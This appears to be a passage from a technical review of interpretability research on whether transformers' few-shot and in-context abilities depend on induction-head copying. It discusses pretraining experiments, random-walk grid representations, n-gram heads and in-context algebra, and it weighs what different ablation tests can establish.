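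The exercises were most frequent at the start of training. After $t$ tokens of ordinary text, the probability of inserting one before the next piece of text was

$$m(t) = 0.5\left(1 - \frac{t}{T}\right)$$

where $T$ is the total amount of ordinary text planned for the run. On average, that makes one exercise for every four pieces of text. The researchers trained models of three sizes on the Pile and gave all models of the same size the same amount of computation.

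The exercises made almost no difference on 14 standard benchmarks, where the billion-parameter models averaged between 23.6% and 24.3% with or without them. On 19 few-shot tasks from the function-vector collection, the billion-parameter model trained only on ordinary text scored 20.0%, while the three trained with exercises scored 14.7% to 15.2%.

Ten of those 19 tasks ask for an item from a list in the prompt, however, so they say little about abilities beyond copying. The other nine involve changing letters, counting them or continuing a series. Averaging only those nine, using the published score for each task, gives:

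| Training text | 130 million parameters | 500 million | 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text only | 6.7% | 10.3% | 19.8% |
| With repeated sequences | 5.2% | 8.7% | 13.8% |
| With reversed sequences | 5.5% | 9.1% | 15.3% |
| With a mixture | 6.4% | 9.5% | 13.0% |

The exercises didn't raise the average at any size. Over all 19 tasks, the 500-million-parameter model with the mixture did score slightly higher than its ordinary counterpart (10.4% against 9.6%), but this lead came from the list tasks, mainly from choosing the first item.

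The exercises didn't always produce more induction heads, which weakens this evidence against a benefit from copying. Sabry and Belz looked at the strongest head in each layer and counted those with a positive induction score. With 130 million parameters, the best of the models with exercises had five such heads and the ordinary model had three. With 500 million, the counts were eight and seven. With one billion, where the gap in accuracy was largest, the best model with exercises had six and the ordinary model had twelve.

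The exercises also replaced some ordinary text, and all the models trained on them predicted ordinary text worse, by about 0.06 nats at one billion parameters. Lower accuracy may be partly due to training on less ordinary text.

The experiment also doesn't show what happens if a model learns to copy sooner. Sabry and Belz found "earlier" induction heads in their smaller models, but by "earlier" they meant in earlier layers of the finished model, not earlier in training.

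Models may learn copying well enough from ordinary text, since almost a third of the tokens in the Pile complete a pair that has already appeared. That would explain why adding copying exercises does little, but it leaves open whether a model could do without copying altogether.

### Can the other abilities develop without strong induction heads?

One structure in a network can be a precondition for a later ability. Şahin and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Angelica Chen and colleagues of masked language models, which learn to fill in missing words. An attention pattern that follows the grammar of the sentence appeared suddenly in those models, and they needed it to acquire certain grammatical abilities later. Induction heads, which also form suddenly, could play a similar role in few-shot learning.

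HAPAX largely removes that event from training. In Vanilla, the heads with prefix-matching scores above 0.8 rose suddenly early on and then declined, while HAPAX's only such head emerged gradually over 1,800 steps. Two more pairs of runs showed the same pattern, with eight and nine heads above 0.8 in the Vanilla models and one and two in the HAPAX models.

Accuracy under target exclusion, where no worked example has the right answer, rose at similar times in HAPAX and Vanilla. In the two additional pairs, both models stayed below 3% until about step 3,000, or 6 billion tokens, and then improved together. Copying came first in those Vanilla runs, where the token-loss difference had already peaked at step 1,600. But HAPAX improved at about the same time without the same burst of strong induction heads, which suggests that few-shot abilities don't have to wait for that burst.

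The similar timing may be partly an effect of target exclusion, which favours a model that avoids the answers already shown. Part of HAPAX's rise in accuracy could come from learning to avoid them, which might hide a delay in the abilities themselves. Past tenses and plurals would give a cleaner comparison, because target exclusion barely affects them. Accuracy can also miss the start of learning, because it changes only when the model's answer changes.

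The HAPAX models also stopped training at step 19,900, not long after the point where function-vector heads became prominent in the Pythia models that Yin and Steinhardt studied. The HAPAX models' function-vector heads may still have been developing. We don't know whether a model without the early burst would fall behind after another hundred thousand steps.

Even so, the result counts heavily against the strong form of the necessity claim. Models can evidently begin to name capitals and form past tenses from worked examples without first developing a large set of strong induction heads. The experiment is also closer to a causal test than observing the order in which abilities appear during ordinary training, because the researchers changed what training rewarded and then watched what developed.

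### Why some matching remains

A weaker claim is that few-shot abilities need some ability to find what followed an earlier occurrence of a token. HAPAX can't rule this out, because it still has heads that do this.

This matching comes partly from previous-token heads. HAPAX training still rewards these heads because they also help join the pieces of a split word. Once a previous-token head exists, any head in a later layer can use its output.

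A trace of prefix matching requires very little beyond a record of preceding tokens. When Şahin and colleagues inserted the layer-4 output of a partly trained Vanilla model into its untrained version, the highest prefix-matching score rose slightly. Layer 4 was the first layer with a strong previous-token head, and neither it nor any earlier layer had a strong prefix-matching head. The inserted output therefore contained a record of preceding tokens but not the output of a finished induction circuit.

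Some untrained heads can match tokens after the insertion, even though their weights are random. Without the inserted output, the vectors at the second "Mrs" and at the "Petrov" that followed the first one have almost nothing in common. With it, both vectors contain some trace of "Mrs", and a few heads will happen to have random weights that respond to the overlap. The three heads that scored highest after the insertion were also among Vanilla's five best at the end of training, so training seems to have strengthened a tendency that was there by chance.

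The starting weights don't explain the one strong matching head in HAPAX. It may have developed because HAPAX training penalises copying, and a model has to find the earlier continuations to avoid repeating them.

That one strong head may also have formed before few-shot accuracy began to rise. So HAPAX might have gone through a weaker version of the same sequence as Vanilla, with matching first and few-shot abilities later. Thresholded-HAPAX could hardly copy, yet it named capitals about as well as Vanilla. But its best matching heads still attended to the right tokens, even though they rarely promoted them. There is therefore much better evidence that few-shot abilities can develop without much copying than that they can develop without matching.

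Yin and Steinhardt suggested removing induction heads during training to see how this affects function-vector heads. This is difficult because, in the failed attempts before HAPAX, models formed the heads again or learned another way to copy. Preventing all matching might require removing previous-token information, and a model without that would probably struggle to write coherent sentences, regardless of what it had learned to do with its context.

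## When does an apparently non-copying ability turn out to be copying?

Transformers readily match earlier text, so an ability that doesn't look like copying may still depend on it. The best-documented dispute is about whether a model that reads a random walk over words learns a map of those words or just remembers which ones appeared next to each other.

### A random walk on a grid

Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR*, placed 16 unrelated words, such as "apple", "bird" and "sand", at random on a four-by-four grid. They then took a random walk, moving at each step to a word above, below or beside the current one. They gave only the resulting list of words to Llama-3.1-8B and measured how much probability the model put on valid next words:

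$$\text{acc}_t = \sum_{w \in \mathcal{N}(w_t)} p(w \mid w_1, \dots, w_t)$$

Here $w_t$ is the current word and $\mathcal{N}(w_t)$ is the set of its neighbours on the grid. Each word has three neighbours on average, so guessing at random among the 16 words scores about 19%. Llama's accuracy rises to about 90% after roughly 1,000 words.

The researchers also averaged the model's internal vectors for each word over the most recent 50 tokens and plotted the averages along their first two principal components. With enough context, the 16 points formed a recognisable grid. To measure this, they used the Dirichlet energy, which is low when neighbouring words have similar vectors:

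$$E = \sum_{i,j} A_{ij}\,\lVert h_i - h_j \rVert^2$$

where $h_i$ is the average vector for word $i$, and $A_{ij}$ is 1 if words $i$ and $j$ are neighbours and 0 otherwise. The energy reached its minimum shortly before accuracy began to climb quickly. Park and colleagues concluded that the model reorganises its representations to match the grid, and that this lets it predict valid moves.

They did consider copying. Their "memorization" baseline gets full marks if the current word has appeared before and zero otherwise. If each word in the list were an independent random choice from $n$ words, the expected score after $l$ words would be

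$$1 - \left(\frac{n-1}{n}\right)^{l}$$

Llama's accuracy rose slowly at first and then steeply, which matched neither this curve nor a version that requires two earlier appearances.

But this baseline assumes that a model copies perfectly after a single example. For 16 words, the baseline predicts 96% after 50 words, and Llama does much worse. A model that copies weakly from one match and more strongly from many would also fall short of the baseline, so the mismatch is hardly evidence of a more sophisticated method.

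### The case for induction circuits

Andy Arditi (2026), in *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits*, offered a simpler explanation. Consecutive words in the walk are always neighbours on the grid, so if "bird" once followed "apple", then "bird" is a valid next word whenever the walk returns to "apple". A model can therefore give valid answers by copying a word that followed the current one earlier, without inferring the grid.

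To test this, Arditi ranked Llama's 1,024 heads twice using repeated random tokens, once by how strongly they showed the induction attention pattern and once by how strongly they showed the previous-token pattern. Arditi then set the outputs of the top heads to zero on 16 walks of 1,400 words. As a control, Arditi removed random heads outside the top 32 of both rankings and averaged the results over four random sets.

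| Heads removed | Accuracy with long context |
|---|---|
| None | about 90% |
| 32 random heads | about 85% |
| Top 4 induction heads | about 60% |
| Top 32 induction heads | about 40% |
| Top 2 previous-token heads | below 60% |
| Top 32 previous-token heads | about 30% |

Accuracy still rose as the walk got longer after ablating the top induction heads, but it levelled off after ablating the top previous-token heads. The induction circuit would produce this difference if weaker induction heads remained after the first ablation, because they could still use the record of preceding words. Ablating the previous-token heads removes the record that all induction heads need.

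The random-head control makes it unlikely that the drops come from general damage, but it doesn't establish the conference abstract's stronger claim that induction circuits can "fully" explain performance. With the top 32 induction heads removed, the model still scored twice as high as guessing would and was still improving. The ablations don't show whether leftover copying accounts for all of the remaining performance.

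Arditi explained the map as a side effect of the previous-token heads. These heads add information about the preceding word to the current word's vector, and in a random walk the preceding word is always a neighbour. Averaged over many visits, each word's vector therefore becomes a mixture of itself and its neighbours:

$$\tilde{e}_i = e_i + \frac{1}{|\mathcal{N}(i)|} \sum_{j \in \mathcal{N}(i)} e_j$$

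After this step, the vectors of two adjacent words each contain part of the other's original vector. The vectors of words two steps apart both contain parts from the neighbours they share, and those of words farther apart have no parts in common. When Arditi applied the formula once to 16 random vectors, the principal components of the resulting vectors formed a clear grid.

The ablations in Llama fit this account. Removing the top 32 previous-token heads disrupted the grid. Removing the top 32 induction heads lowered accuracy to about 40% but left the grid intact, so the model can represent the grid and still do the task badly.

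Arditi acknowledges that the explanation is incomplete. Real attention heads transform the information they pass on instead of simply adding it. The explanation also doesn't account for why the grid becomes visible only after many words, even though the previous-token heads work from the start of the walk. *Provable Low-Frequency Bias of In-Context Learning of Representations* (2025) offers a fuller theory, in which transformers have a general bias towards representations that vary smoothly across the graph.

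### Does the model use its map?

A side effect can still contribute to the model's accuracy. Jack Ransome (2026), in *In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?*, found three directions in Llama's residual stream that captured most of the map. Removing them lowered accuracy from 89.4% to 69.5%, whereas removing three random directions left it at 89.7%.

Ransome also removed what he calls "copy heads", apparently the previous-token heads. Removing the top 32 lowered accuracy to 28%, and removing the three directions as well lowered it to 20%, almost the level of guessing. He concludes that the map is a significant part of how these heads contribute to performance.

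The drop shows that the model uses something in those directions. But if the map is a mixture of words and their predecessors, the same directions also carry the record of preceding words that induction needs. Three random directions out of 4,096 probably carry almost none of that record, so they are a weak control. A better control would remove directions that distinguish the 16 words equally well but don't arrange them in a grid.

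Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026), in *Belief or Circuitry?*, argue that the model uses both copying and knowledge of the graph, in parallel. They mixed walks on a grid with walks on a ring over the same 16 words and found both shapes in the model's vectors, in separate principal components at right angles to each other. They think copying would have produced a single blended representation. However, principal components are always at right angles, and a blend of two sets of neighbours could still show the grid along some components and the ring along others. Their measure of the ring's geometry should fall as the ring forms, but it rose from 0.785 with a short context to 0.828 with a long one.

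Kowalyshyn and colleagues also ran Llama on a grid walk and a ring walk that ended at the same word, then replaced the final vector in the ring run with the one from the grid run. At layer 30 of 32, this moved the model's preference 99% of the way to the grid's neighbours. The replacement also made the model favour neighbours that the ring walk had never shown next to that word, which they take as evidence that the model is doing more than repeating observed pairs.

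Those pairs had almost certainly appeared in the grid walk, though. In 1,400 steps, a random walk crosses each of the grid's 24 connections about 58 times on average. By layer 30, the vector may already contain an answer that induction heads copied from the grid walk, so moving the vector would move that answer too. The researchers did not remove any heads, so they could not check this.

*Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (Lepori et al., 2026) provides some evidence that the map is mostly a by-product. The tested models formed such representations but had trouble using them for later tasks.

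A more decisive test would use a walk that never steps between one particular pair of neighbours. The other pairs would still determine where both words are on the grid. If the model ranked the missing neighbour above a word from across the grid, copying observed pairs couldn't explain it. *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models* (2026) uses a related design, in which the walk moves over hidden nodes and each step shows the model a random one of the words assigned to that node. A valid next word may therefore never have followed the current one.

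### Counting what came next

Random walks need only pairs of words, but other sequences depend on longer stretches of context. For *In-Context Language Learning*, Akyürek, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on strings from small artificial languages. A random machine with 4 to 12 internal states generated each language, and its current state determined which symbols could come next. Each prompt contained 10 to 20 strings from one language, and the test languages were new to the model.

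The researchers found what they call an n-gram head in an eight-layer model with one head per layer. The heads in layers 2 and 3 each attend to the previous token, so together they record the last two tokens at every position. The head in layer 5 then attends to the tokens that followed earlier occurrences of the current two tokens. In A B C ... A B, it attends to C, whereas an ordinary induction head would attend to any token that had followed B.

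A model can combine counts from matches of different lengths. In simplified form, the prediction would be

$$p(v) = w_0\,\hat{p}_0(v) + w_1\,\hat{p}_1(v) + w_2\,\hat{p}_2(v)$$

where $\hat{p}_k(v)$ is how often $v$ followed earlier matches of the last $k$ tokens ($\hat{p}_0$ is simply how often $v$ has occurred), and the weights add up to 1. Suppose the prompt ends in "nh". Earlier, "h" appeared eight times, followed by "a" three times and by "b" five times, but "a" followed both times that "h" came after "n". Matching only "h" favours "b". With a weight of 0.6 on the two-token match and 0.4 on the one-token match, "a" gets 0.75 and "b" gets 0.25.

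Combining counts from short and long matches is more than copying in one sense, because the model has to estimate how likely each continuation is and learn how much weight to give a rare long match relative to many short ones. But its evidence still comes entirely from earlier text, and the counts can't favour a symbol that is missing from the context. Any token that completes a repeated sequence of three also completes a repeated pair, so the pair rule that Şahin and colleagues use counts it as copyable. The ability therefore seems to be a better way of using past continuations rather than an alternative to them.

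A model that had worked out the hidden machine would be doing something else. It could recognise that two different strings lead to the same state and use what followed one to predict what follows the other. To see which method the transformers resembled, Akyürek and colleagues measured the total variation distance between predictions:

$$\text{TVD}(p,q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_v |p(v) - q(v)|$$

The distance is 0 for identical predictions and 1 for predictions with no overlap. A 12-layer transformer was 0.16 from a small network that received only the counts and learned to weigh them, and 0.21 from a standard model that uses matches of up to two tokens. It was 0.31 from an algorithm for inferring the hidden machine and 0.36 from the true language.

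The transformer's predictions therefore look more like counting. But the comparison covered only the first 100 symbols of each prompt, where even an ideal learner would have had limited evidence about the machine. The transformers' internal vectors also indicated whether two positions shared a hidden state more accurately than those of other architectures, so the transformers may encode more about the machine than their predictions suggest.

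### Algebra with changing letters

Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues (*In-Context Algebra*, 2025) designed a task that copying often can't solve. They trained a four-layer transformer on facts such as "kb = i", which says that combining k with b gives i. Each letter stands for an element of a group, a set with an operation that follows certain rules, such as the hours on a clock under addition. The element each letter stands for changes with every sequence, so the model has to work out what each letter does from the other facts in the sequence.

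The model can answer many questions by copying, because the same fact has already appeared in the prompt. This is true of about 45% of questions after 50 facts and about 90% after 200. The model was therefore also tested on questions "xy =" where neither "xy" nor "yx" had appeared before. Its accuracy on these stayed low early in training, then rose abruptly to nearly perfect for long prompts.

They wrote programs for five possible methods and ran them in a fixed order, counting for each one only the questions that the earlier ones couldn't answer. The figures are averages over prompts of different lengths:

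| Method | Ordinary questions | Questions without either kind of copying |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the same fact | 67.9% | – |
| Copy the fact with its letters swapped | 12.1% | – |
| Recognise the identity element | 4.2% | 28.7% |
| Eliminate impossible answers | 2.7% | 39.1% |
| Chain facts together | 3.6% | 16.9% |
| All methods | 90.4% | 84.7% |
| Model's accuracy | 92.4% | 87.3% |

The identity element leaves any element unchanged, as zero does in addition. If the prompt contains "dc = c", then d is the identity and "dp" must equal p.

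Elimination relies on the rule that combining one element with two different elements gives two different results. Suppose a group consists of a, b and c, and the question is "bc =". If "bb = c" has appeared, "bc" can't also be c. If "cc = b" has appeared too, "bc" can't be b either, which leaves a.

The programs show which questions each method could answer, but not that the model uses that method. For example, the model gets only about 60% right on questions designed for chaining facts together. If it answered every identity and elimination question but only 60% of the chaining questions, it would score about 78%, so roughly 9 points of its 87.3% must come from questions that none of the programs can solve. Perhaps it eliminates some answers and guesses among the rest, but Todd and colleagues don't explain this part.

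The researchers found direct evidence for several of the methods. One attention head in the last layer does nearly all the copying. When they took its output from a prompt with a copyable answer and inserted it into a prompt without one, the probability of that answer rose by 0.91, compared with at most 0.08 for any other head. When they planted a false copy of a fact, the head promoted the wrong answer too.

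The same head also helps with identity questions, but there it suppresses a letter instead of copying it. Another head promotes both letters in the question. The copying head then attends to earlier facts that involve the identity and lowers the identity letter's logit, which leaves the other letter as the answer. For elimination, the researchers found that one part of the final attention output favours letters from the right group and another suppresses the ruled-out ones. Changing either part changed the model's answers as predicted.

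The model learned to copy before it learned these other methods, and Todd and colleagues suggest that the later ones build on copying. It also did almost perfectly on groups of eight elements that it had never seen in training. It did well on semigroups, which must follow only some of the group rules, and less well on quasigroups, which must follow others. Its accuracy collapsed on magmas, whose only rule is that combining two elements gives another element of the set. So when there was no answer to retrieve, the model seems to have relied on rules that magmas don't have to follow.

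### Abstract rules with arbitrary tokens

*Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Yang, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) studied a simpler case in Llama3-70B. The prompt gives two examples of a pattern, ABA or ABB, and the start of a third. After "lamp river lamp, cloud nail cloud, fork tree", the answer is "fork". The tokens are random and the examples share none of them, so there is no earlier pair to repeat. The model was right 95% of the time.

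Yang and colleagues propose three stages:

1. In early layers, symbol abstraction heads label the last token of each example by its role. At the second "lamp", for instance, they record that it matches the first item.
2. In middle layers, symbolic induction heads use the earlier examples to predict which role comes next.
3. In late layers, retrieval heads find the token with that role in the unfinished example and raise its probability.

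To find these heads, the researchers compared prompts in which the same token had different roles. Moving the output of certain heads from an ABB prompt to an ABA prompt shifted the model's answer towards the ABB rule. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) later found three heads with similar properties in the first layer of another model.

The last stage copies a token from the prompt, but a match between tokens doesn't determine which one. This resembles the fuzzy copying that Olsson and colleagues described, except that it depends on the tokens' roles rather than on similar meanings.

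These roles may be too simple to call "abstract variables," though. In this task, A is always the first item of the example and B the second, so the model only has to decide which of two positions to copy from. Yang and colleagues themselves suggest that the early heads carry information about position within the example. Testing examples of varying length, with irrelevant tokens between the items, would show whether the heads follow the role when its position changes.

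### What each test can establish

If the answer is absent from the context, the model can't have copied it word for word. Its absence is good evidence of an ability beyond copying when there are many possible answers, as with capitals. When there are few, as in the sentiment task, this evidence can mislead, because the model may be able to find the answer by elimination. The presence of the answer doesn't prove copying. In the algebra and pattern tasks, the answer is always in the prompt, and the hard part is choosing it.

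If a model stays accurate after researchers remove some of its copying heads, it can do the task without those heads, but other heads may still be copying. Llama kept improving on the grid walk without its top 32 induction heads, but it had 992 heads left. A drop in accuracy is ambiguous too, because a head can have several functions. Removing the copying head from the algebra model would presumably hurt its answers to identity questions, even though the head's role there is to suppress a letter.

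If an explicit copying rule fails to reproduce a model's answers, that rules out only that exact rule. The memorization baseline for the grid walk failed because it copied too well, so a weaker form of copying could still explain the results. Success on questions that copying can't answer is much more informative. On the algebra questions without a matching fact in either order, the two copying programs answer none and the model averages 87.3%, so it must be using the other facts in some way besides copying.
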